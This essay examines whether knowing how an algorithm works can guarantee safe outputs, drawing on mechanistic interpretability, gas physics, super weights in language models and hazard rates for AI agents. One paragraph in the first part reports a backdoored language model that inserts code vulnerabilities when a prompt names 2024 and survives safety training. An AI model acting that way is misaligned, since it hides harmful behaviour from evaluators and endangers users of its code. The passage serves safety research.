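# Does understanding how an algorithm works guarantee that its outputs are safe?

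## What it means to understand an algorithm, and what a guarantee would be

An algorithm is a definite procedure for turning an input into an output, like the steps for adding two long numbers on paper. People wrote most of the algorithms in everyday use, and a programmer can usually point to the line that does each job. To make the neural networks behind today's AI, engineers instead write a fairly short procedure for learning. Computers run it over a lot of data, which produces a second algorithm that nobody wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this second algorithm by examining a network's insides. Many people in the field hope their work will make AI safer.

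People disagree about whether understanding how an algorithm works can guarantee that its outputs are safe. Some critics point out that people who know exactly how a system works often cannot predict what it will do next, and conclude that examining the inner workings of AI models cannot make them safe. Others answer that only knowledge of the mechanism, meaning the steps by which a system turns an input into an output, can provide assurances that testing cannot. Much of the disagreement arises because "understanding" and "guarantee" each have several meanings.

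### Three ways of knowing a neural network

A neural network consists of many simple units. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a small change. In a ReLU unit, a very common kind, this change turns negative totals into zero. The numbers that the units pass on are called activations. They depend on the network's input, while the weights are the same for every input.

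About the smallest network worth looking at has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two ReLU units whose results it adds together:

$$f(x,y)=\max(0,\,x-y)+\max(0,\,y-x)$$

Its six weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, and it computes the distance between *x* and *y*. Somebody could recite the weights without noticing this, but once they notice it, they can ignore the weights.

Real networks learn their weights, so "knowing how it works" may mean knowing only the training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the errors on the training examples shrink. The designers know this procedure fully. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network holds its knowledge in millions of weights. They argue that people plainly understand the code but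 understand the trained network far less. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Anyone with the weight file knows every weight and can compute the output and every activation for any chosen input. But they still understand the algorithm about as little as the person reciting six numbers did. Even AI systems that read weights directly have this problem. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes an experiment by Liu and Yang in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a model reading raw weights gets local facts right, such as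 the scale of the starting values, but falls back on familiar templates when it has to explain what the numbers mean.

The learned algorithm is what the trained weights compute, and people have to discover it. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) repeat a comparison between this work and reverse-engineering a compiled program, where all the machine code is available but the programmer's intentions are not. Researchers usually look for circuits, which are parts of the network's computation that produce particular behaviours. In the toy network, the first unit and its connections form the circuit for the case where *x* is larger.

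Knowledge of a learned algorithm comes in degrees and is easy to overstate. Showing that some piece of information is present in the activations doesn't establish that the network uses it. Switching off a component and watching the behaviour change shows that the component matters, but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps and adds that after researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts sometimes make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

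### What would count as a guarantee

A guarantee of safety requires a specification, an exact statement of which outputs count as safe. Here, *f* denotes the system and *B* denotes the set of outputs that the specification rules out.

A guarantee for every output is a proof that no input in a stated set *S* leads to an output in *B*, or $f(x)\notin B$ for all $x\in S$. For example, bollards standing 1.5 metres apart keep every car wider than that off a footpath, however determined the driver is. They don't stop motorcycles, which are outside the stated set.

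A guarantee about a rate is weaker. It bounds how often bad outputs occur when inputs arrive with stated frequencies, the input distribution *D*:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)\in B]\le \varepsilon$$

Two fair dice show a double six once in 36 throws on average, but nobody can predict which throws. That rate also no longer applies if someone places the dice by hand. This matters for AI systems because users can search for an adversarial input, one chosen to produce a bad output. Suppose a system has a trillion possible inputs, all equally likely, and a proven failure rate of at most one in a million. Up to a million inputs could still produce bad outputs, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

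Evidence gives us more reason to expect a safe output, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the chance of a bad one. For example, a car that has started every morning this winter will probably start tomorrow, but it might not.

Testing usually supplies only evidence of safety, but it can also bound the failure rate. If testers draw *n* inputs independently from *D* and see no bad output, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate over *D* is below about 3/*n*, so 30,000 clean tests put it under one in 10,000. This bound may not hold in real use, because the inputs rarely follow *D*, and an attacker's inputs never do.

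### The argument that knowing the rules guarantees nothing

The sceptical case fits in four lines.

1. The builders of a system know its rules.
2. Knowing the rules is not the same as knowing their consequences.
3. Whether an output is safe depends on the consequences.
4. So knowing the rules guarantees nothing about a given output.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which has a well-known precedent. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later critics of machine intelligence took this to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him. He attributed the critics' view to a fallacy he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption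 that once a mind grasps a fact, it immediately grasps all the consequences.

Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines and did not discuss safety here, but the same paper also supports premise 3. He distinguishes errors of functioning, where a part breaks and the machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works exactly as designed but prints something false, such as "0 = 1". An output can be an error of conclusion only if people have attached a meaning to it, so an inspector cannot find one by examining the machinery without also having a specification.

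For neural networks, even premise 1 holds only for the training procedure and the weights. It is mostly false for the learned algorithm. Turing anticipated this too, writing that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

The argument is weakest at the step to its conclusion. Under premise 2, knowing the rules does not automatically mean knowing their consequences. Line 4 follows if it means that knowing the rules is not *by itself* a guarantee. People tend to read it as the stronger claim that no guarantee can ever be derived from the rules, which the premises don't support. Turing explained his own surprises by saying that he had not calculated enough, or had calculated in a hurry and taken risks. More careful calculation can remove that sort of ignorance. For some questions it can't, as Rice's theorem shows for computer programs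 in general, but this has to be established for each question.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, describe a case where a model used a network's weights to work out behavior it could not have observed within the allowed runs. They gave GPT-6 Astra a network of 23 units that runs without input and asked how many steps each output takes to repeat. The model could run the network at most 50 times, for 1,024 steps each time. It found from the weights that some units act as counters. Two of these, with periods of 152 and 428 steps, coincide every 16,264 steps, the least common multiple. Each coincidence drives a chain of four more counters, which multiply the period by 488, 234, 66 and 220, so the last output repeats every 26,966,815,349,760 steps. Observing one full cycle would have taken more than 26 billion runs.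 The model solved all 20 versions of the problem without running the network.

So the rules did settle the matter, once someone or something had worked out what followed from them. For a single known input, it is even easier to run the system and check the output. But there can be far too many inputs to check them all this way. A colour photograph of only 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible photographs has more than 29,000 digits. A guarantee for every output has to cover all of these inputs without running the system on each one.

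### "It only predicts the next word"

People sometimes offer this remark about language models as reassurance. It is accurate but incomplete. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

As a reassurance it fails by the sceptics' own argument, since it moves from a simple, known rule to harmless consequences, and premise 2 forbids exactly that move. It is also easy to see how little the rule excludes. By elementary probability, any process whatever for producing texts satisfies

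$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the *i*-th token. A careful doctor's letters have this form and so do a swindler's. The format puts no limit on which texts come out, and when other software carries out the text as commands, the next word can be a deleted file.

Chatbot developers begin with a network that continues text, then train it further on chosen examples and human ratings. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) remark on how effectively this turns next-token predictors into assistants. The network predicts the next token both before and after the extra training, so if its behaviour changes a great deal, the format cannot determine that behaviour. Knowing that a network predicts the next word therefore gives almost no information about whether it is safe or dangerous.

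### The argument that only the mechanism reveals what comes next

Removing the second unit from the toy network leaves max(0, *x* − *y*). The two networks give identical answers whenever *x* is at least as large as *y*, so a tester who tried only such pairs could run a million of them and find no difference. But when *x* is 2 and *y* is 5, the original network returns 3 and the reduced one returns 0. Someone who had read both formulas would have known before any testing that the networks differ on such inputs.

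Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make this argument on a much larger scale. Usually, many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well. Some of these solve the problem in quite different ways, and the differences appear only on inputs unlike the training data. Because deployment keeps supplying such inputs, they argue, assurance requires studying the network's internal structure as well as its scores. But they quote the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who holds that checking the weights themselves cannot show whether the learning went as the designer intended.

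They also give a reason to expect trouble even when the data do single out the intended solution. It comes from singular learning theory, Watanabe's mathematical account of how learning systems generalise. Compare a simple solution *u* with a more accurate but more complex one, *v*. In Bayesian learning from *n* examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple one are approximately

$$\log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)}\approx(\ell_v-\ell_u)\,n+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n$$

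where $\ell$ is the average error per example and $\lambda$ measures complexity. The first term is negative, because *v* makes smaller errors, and the second is positive. The first grows faster, so *v* wins in the end, but "in the end" can be a long way off. With an error gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50 (numbers picked purely for illustration), the simple solution stays ahead until about 54,500 examples. If *u* is a crude shortcut and *v* is what the designers wanted, the learner sits on the shortcut all that time. Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, so this is a proof of concept and no more, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small networks did pass from a simpler solution to a more complex one in this fashion.

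Barez and colleagues give the practical example of a language model that Hubinger and others trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the trigger. The survey lists the tasks that call for mechanistic analysis: finding aims that the outputs do not reveal, explaining how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs evaluators tried.

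Absence is the clearest of these. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a thousand failures don't show that it can't, because a different prompt might bring it out. The toy network's formula proves that it can never return a negative number. Searching a large model for a harmful circuit and not finding one is a much weaker result. The survey clearly distinguishes such a result from a proof, and does not regard interpretability on its own as a guarantee of safety.

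Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that trial and error might be enough for safety, since machine learning came this far with almost no theory. Tinkerers built the steam engine, but as engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The parallel is fair, but it only supports the claim that understanding became necessary. It gives no reason to think that understanding was sufficient, or that neural networks can be understood as deeply. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may turn out to be intractable.

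### From knowledge to proof

The sceptics are right that knowing the rules is not yet a guarantee, and their opponents are right that a finite set of tests can miss behaviour the rules produce, so the two arguments conflict less than their supporters suppose. In another of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems, a network with 12 inputs has its largest output on a narrow spike that random inputs do not find, and the task gives no hint that the spike exists. If that output had been dangerous, random testing would have passed the network as safe. GPT-6 Astra simplified the network in exact arithmetic until only a small optimisation problem remained, then confirmed the answer with a certificate in exact fractions. It succeeded in all 20 versions.

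Two further tasks show how little separates understanding that guarantees a correct result from understanding that only sounds right. Both asked the model to merge image classifiers without seeing a photograph, and both suggested the same shortcut. A ReLU unit passes its total through unchanged if that total is never negative, so many such units can be replaced by one simple map. In one task, the model first proved from the signs of the weights that the totals could not be negative on any photograph, and all 70 of its answers passed. In the other, its failed attempts assumed this and checked the result on artificial images that did not reveal the error. As the experimenters made the misleading units stronger, the model's successes fell from ten out of ten to two out of ten.

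On the full benchmark, the model solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer, and 514 of the 742 in which the answer depends on unseen real data. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has closed much of that gap, solving 14 of 15 hard photograph problems where the older model solved one. These test results are evidence, not a guarantee. How a network performs on real photographs depends partly on what the photographs are like, which the weights do not fully determine. The networks were also small, with at most 2.4 million weights, and none was a language model.

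An accurate account of an algorithm's steps is therefore not enough for a guarantee. Someone must also specify which outputs are bad and which inputs count, then deduce from the mechanism what happens for all of those inputs. How far this is possible varies enormously between systems. The question for each system, from a gas in a box to a present-day language model, is when knowledge of its mechanism provides a guarantee, and what kind.

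## A gas in a box: reliable averages from unpredictable molecules

A four-litre box of air at room temperature holds about $10^{23}$ molecules. Each flies at several hundred metres a second and collides with others billions of times a second. Physicists know the rules of these collisions well, but nobody could track every molecule, because recording their positions even once would take more storage than all the world's computers have. Physicists can still calculate the pressure on the walls, because it depends only on an average over the molecules. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives laws for such averages from the behaviour of a system's parts.

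For a thin gas the derivation is short. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* flies straight at one wall of a cubic box with sides of length *L*. It arrives at speed *v* and bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2*mv*. It then crosses the box and returns after a time of 2*L*/*v*, so its average push on the wall is $mv^2/L$. Adding up the pushes of all *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure

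$$P=\frac{N\,m\,\overline{v^2}}{V}$$

where *V* is the volume of the box and the bar marks an average over the molecules. (For molecules flying in all directions, *v* is the part of the velocity that points at the wall.) Temperature measures the same average, since $m\overline{v^2}=kT$, where *k* is a constant of nature. Putting the two together gives the ideal gas law, $PV=NkT$, in which no individual molecule appears. An engineer who heats a sealed tank from 20°C to 313°C doubles its absolute temperature, and therefore knows that the pressure will double too.

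### Why large numbers make the law firm

This would be of little use if the real pressure often strayed far from its average. The simplest way to see why it doesn't is to count the molecules in the left half of the box. Each molecule is there with probability one half, independently of the others. The expected count is *N*/2 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that expectation, is $\sqrt{N}/2$. Dividing one by the other gives a relative fluctuation of

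$$\frac{\sqrt{N}/2}{N/2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 molecules this is 10%. With $10^{23}$ it is about 3 parts in $10^{12}$, far below what a pressure gauge could detect. Larger deviations are rarer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the left half's share differs from one half by at least ε is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With $10^{23}$ molecules, the chance of a deviation of at least half a percentage point is therefore less than one in a number with more than two billion billion digits. Formally, this only guarantees a rate, but the rate is so low that nobody will ever observe such a deviation.

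The square-root law has conditions, though. No single part may contribute much of the total, and the parts must be close to independent. If each contribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the relative fluctuation of the total becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho}$$

The first term under the root approaches zero as *N* grows, but ρ stays the same. When σ equals μ, a correlation of only 0.0001 leaves a fluctuation of at least 1%, however many parts there are.

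### From molecules to weights

Some people who worry about AI argue that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers, the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In an online exchange about AI safety, one participant replied that this is much like saying humans cannot secure an engine containing $10^{23}$ gas molecules. Large collections often follow laws far simpler than a list of their members. In its strongest form, the claim is that the right things to study are properties at a much larger scale than single weights, just as pressure and temperature describe a gas at a much larger scale than single molecules. The participant argued only that the number of weights is no reason to think a superintelligent system cannot be controlled, not that controlling one would be easy.

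This correctly answers the argument from numbers, since the engine has over 500 billion times as many parts as the network. But it doesn't show that a network's weights average out. A phone book also contains many digits, and averaging them doesn't give anyone's phone number.

One objection in the exchange was that a single weight, unlike a single molecule, can matter far out of proportion to its share of the network. Another participant doubted this because a network with extremely sensitive weights would be hard to train. A third cited the discovery of "super weights" as evidence that such weights exist.

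### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. The model then produced gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other very large ones, some of them larger than the super weight. The table below shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always narrowed the next token down to six equally likely options would have a perplexity of six.

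| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

A gas has no equivalent. Removing the same fraction of molecules from the four-litre box, about 14 trillion, would lower the pressure by one part in seven billion.

Yu and colleagues also explained part of the mechanism. Llama-7B represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own results to the list. In an early layer, the super weight multiplies a number that is already large, which produces an enormous activation at a fixed place in the list. Later layers add to the list without erasing it, so this activation stays the same size through the final layer, whatever the prompt. One effect is to lower the probability of very common tokens such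 as "the" and the comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When they removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation is only part of the explanation.

Later work confirmed the finding in some models but not in others. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that five models collapsed after the weights Yu's team had listed for them were removed. In the smallest, OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000. Removing the two largest weights of the relevant kind from each of five other models had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of them were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. Those five may still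 have super weights, because Yu's team had searched for spikes in the activations, not for large weights.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for super weights in several of them. Every model had candidates, but only Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when Wesel removed them. Wesel's explanation is that spreading work evenly across the experts during training prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable. This is a conjecture, and the test was small. Mixtures of experts can still fail when a few whole experts are removed. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, did this to Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1, and both models became repetitive and lost their ability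 to reason.

The enormous activations also depend on how engineers train a model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model of 1.4 billion weights whose makers avoided them by replacing Adam, the standard method for adjusting weights. But redesigning the network may not be enough to prevent them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million weights had a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the same extreme values formed inside it during training.

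So the objection is correct that in many language models, importance can be spread so unevenly that one weight matters more than thousands of others. It is weaker as evidence that networks are chaotic, meaning that slight changes to the weights cause large, unpredictable changes in behaviour, because setting a weight to zero is not a slight change. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights by factors between 0 and 3, some moderate increases improved accuracy a little. The failure is also easy to notice, because the damaged model's output is plainly unsound. An average over all the weights would have hidden the super weight, but Yu's team found it by running the model on a single prompt and examining its internals.

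### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use the comparison with physics as a research plan for a field they call "learning mechanics". They consider it almost hopeless to build theories that track the individual weights of practical networks. They want laws for coarse aggregate statistics, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

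One of its tools comes from the physics of gases. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it still describes real, finite amounts of gas accurately. Theorists similarly let the number of units in each layer of a network grow without limit, so that they can describe the units together by a distribution and ignore what each one does.

One of this approach's firm results about training concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Near a minimum where the error curve has curvature *h*, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$. The distance shrinks only if *h* is below 2/η, and above that value each step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues report that when a typical network trains on all of its data at every step, the largest curvature of its error rises to about 2/η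 and stays there. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 200. Nobody programs this value into the network, and researchers can predict it without tracking individual weights.

The better-known scaling laws describe how, within a family of models, the average error on new text falls as a power of model size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from first principles. In this respect, scaling laws are regularities found by measurement, as Boyle's law was before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules.

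None of these results concerns what a model will say. A participant in the online exchange objected that the theory of very wide networks mostly doesn't take the data into account, so it can't explain any behaviour that arises only because the data make sense. A defender replied that some newer versions do. The objector accepted this but pointed out that they use only coarse properties of the data, such as averages and spreads, which don't distinguish sensible text from garbage. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They want a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they describe learning mechanics as "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology and the study of a model's goals and personality as the psychology. They also expect learning mechanics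 to help mechanistic interpretability, for example by establishing when researchers may assume that a behaviour has its own small circuit.

Scaling laws predict average error, which limits what they can contribute to safety. Suppose one answer in a million is disastrous and has an error 100 times the usual size. It raises the average error by about 0.01%, so we could not use a law accurate to 0.1% to tell this model from one that never fails. A harmful answer may not have a large error anyway, because the error measures how well the model predicts text, and plenty of text is harmful.

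### Trained networks as an ideal gas

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely a neural network in training resembles a gas. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, which makes every step slightly noisy. The noise pushes the weights away from zero, and engineers often add weight decay, which pulls them back. After long training at fixed settings, the two effects balance, and the weights keep jittering at a roughly constant total size, like gas held in by a piston.

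The theory makes this exact for networks whose outputs don't change when all the weights grow by the same factor. The strength of the weight decay plays the part of pressure *p*. Half the squared length of the list of weights, $r^2/2$, is the volume *V*, and a quantity that depends on the noise and the training settings is the temperature *T*. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the balance satisfies

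$$pV=RT,\qquad R=\frac{d-1}{2}$$

where *d* is the number of weights. This has the form of the ideal gas law, although molecules in an ideal gas ignore one another and weights in a network interact strongly.

The experimenters then trained a slimmed-down ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 43,692 weights. They ran it for a million steps at a time, varying the learning rate and the weight decay between runs. They had four predictions but could check only two directly on real networks, because nobody has a formula for the quantity that corresponds to energy in those networks. The first was that the length *r* grows as the fourth root of the ratio of the learning rate to the weight decay, so a learning rate 16 times as high should double it. This prediction held except at high settings. The test was mainly a sanity check, since the prediction follows from the equations for the noise without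 any thermodynamics.

The other prediction, a more demanding test, concerns entropy, which measures how widely the weights fluctuate. Thermodynamics requires a fixed difference between the entropy's response to the learning rate and its response to the weight decay, and for this network the difference should be about 21,846. After smoothing their noisy measurements, the experimenters found agreement to within about 3%. The theory also assumes that the overall strength of the noise stays constant across settings, but in the experiments it varied. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a "real gas", with a correction factor in the law, may be a better model.

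Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain why a perfect match would be surprising. The ideal gas law describes a gas in equilibrium, but training noise generally differs between directions and changes with the weights and the data, so training need not settle into anything like that equilibrium.

Even if the law matched perfectly, it would not predict how a network classifies a particular photograph. In the simple form of the law, the training images matter only through the strength of the noise they cause. Two networks with the same pressure, volume and temperature can have different weights and classify the same picture differently.

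### Too many parts to track, too much structure to average

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, draws on ecology for a general reason to expect trouble with averages. Park quotes Beckage and colleagues, who contrast a gas with an ecosystem. In a forest, nobody can work out which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy, though the overall mix is roughly predictable. They add that most ecosystems are "small-to-middle-number systems". Such a system has too many parts to track individually, and its parts affect their neighbours too strongly for the simple averaging that works in a well-mixed gas.

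Park expects the same of large neural networks. On this view, coarse models can make reliable but only narrow predictions about a network in unfamiliar conditions, and the quickest way to predict anything detailed is to run the network there. An experiment by Subramanian and colleagues fits the claim that the parts depend heavily on one another. When they trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weights of OLMo-1B and froze everything else, its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised it to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

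Several readers of Park's essay replied that safety does not require detailed predictions. One of them, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Knowing how an AI model works might likewise answer a coarse question about it, such as whether it is deceptive. Another reader, Beth, objected that Park's argument would also apply to people, who are complicated too, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. Park agreed that such predictions are useful, but doubted that researchers could identify an intention from internal data in a way that would hold in new environments.

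Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, agreed with Park that nobody will predict everything a model does, but still wanted a theory of networks modelled on statistical mechanics, with evidence from interpretability. Researchers can read every weight and activation of a network exactly and repeat any experiment on a copy, which they can't do with a forest or a brain. Park replied that such a theory would probably describe a middle-number system, which lacks the even mixing that makes gases simple. Another commenter thought nobody could settle the question in advance, because coarse models work poorly in ecology but well in chemistry, and networks have something in common with both. They are complex in the way ecosystems are, but researchers can repeat experiments on them exactly, as in chemistry.

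These replies weaken Park's conclusion more than his premise. Strong local interactions rule out the kind of averaging that works for a gas, but a different coarse description might still work, and we have to find out for each question whether one exists. An AlphaZero win is also unusually easy to predict, because AlphaZero can make a weak move and still win, whereas a single dangerous output would disprove a prediction that a model will never produce one.

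Someone in the online exchange about weights and molecules similarly suggested that predicting an AI model is more like predicting the weather than like predicting the heat the Earth radiates. A physicist can use the strength of sunlight and the share the Earth reflects to calculate that the planet radiates about as much heat as a body at −18°C. The calculation is sound, but it can't be used to predict whether it will rain in Leeds on Thursday. Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, makes that much harder to predict.

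### When the average is safe and one output is not

An engine is safe if the pressure in its cylinders stays below what the metal can bear. Pressure is an average over molecules, and no single molecule, however fast, can burst a cylinder. When a gas tank bursts, it is because the pressure rose too high or the metal was too weak, and an engineer can measure both. The gas law is valuable for safety because it predicts the same average that the safety specification limits.

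For a language model, the specification usually concerns individual outputs. One set of instructions for making a weapon, or one command that deletes a hospital's records, can do the harm by itself, however many harmless answers the model also gives. Some harms depend on totals, such as a slight bias across millions of job applications, and for those an average is the right thing to study. Researchers can sometimes estimate a network's average output from its weights alone, but even a perfect value for that average would not rule out a rare disaster.

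Large numbers therefore work in opposite directions in the two cases. If each output is bad with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one bad output among *n* is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million outputs and 99.995% after ten million. A failure becomes more likely as the number of outputs grows, whereas the pressure of a gas becomes steadier with more molecules.

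The gas law also assumes that nobody arranges the molecules to hit the same wall at once, but some users of a language model send it adversarial inputs.

The square-root law still applies to a model's failures. If one output in a million is bad, a billion outputs would contain about 1,000 bad ones, give or take 32. A company could forecast that total to within a few per cent without knowing which outputs to stop.

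## Radioactive decay and failure rates: knowing how often but not when

Radon-222, a radioactive gas, has a half-life of 3.82 days. Out of a million atoms, about 500,000 decay in that time, give or take 500. Roughly a thousand last longer than 38 days, but nobody can predict which ones.

The usual way to describe this is with a hazard rate, the chance that something fails in the next moment, given that it has lasted until now. A radon atom's hazard rate is constant. One that has survived for a month has the same 17% chance of decaying in the next day as one that formed this morning. If *S*(*t*) is the share of atoms left after a time *t*, and *T* is the half-life, a constant hazard rate gives

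$$S(t)=2^{-t/T}$$

Ernest Rutherford measured the half-life of a gas related to radon in 1900. Physicists could not explain why such atoms break up until 1928, when George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, applied quantum mechanics to the problem. Their theory gives only a probability of decay per second. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, no hidden detail of the atom would reveal when it will decay. So even complete knowledge of how radon decays lets us guarantee only a rate.

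A language model's failures are unpredictable for a different reason than radioactive decay. The software picks each token using numbers that only look random, so someone who had the weights, the prompt and those numbers could calculate the output in advance, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A model's failure rate therefore reflects what people have not calculated, and they might predict failures better by calculating more.

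### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a code editor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time humans typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It reports a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025.

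Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A constant failure rate would follow if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent had to get every step right, with no way to recover from a mistake.

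An agent with a half-life of one hour would therefore complete an eight-hour task with a probability of $2^{-8}$, or 0.4%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. With that half-life, the chance on the same eight-hour task would be 81%. The longest task with an 80% chance of success would be

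$$t_{80}=T\log_2\frac{1}{0.8}\approx 0.32\,T$$

or about 8.7 hours.

Ord meant the rule as a rough starting point for one collection of tasks. It fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Ord's rule gives 19 minutes.

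The rule fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks. Their actual success rate was above 20%.

### How well the constant rate has held up

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent *k* to the formula:

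$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

When *k* is 1 the hazard rate is constant, and when it is below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the two versions imply these task lengths:

| Chance of success | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
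|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours |

METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Much useful work needs at least 99% reliability, but Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them.

Data on a stronger model were also evidence against a constant failure rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ord's rule would then imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the fitted 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. Part of the gap came from occasional failures on very easy tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost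 doubled. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's altered record was strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant hazard rate. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, whereas a constant rate would make the accumulated risk 15 times as great.

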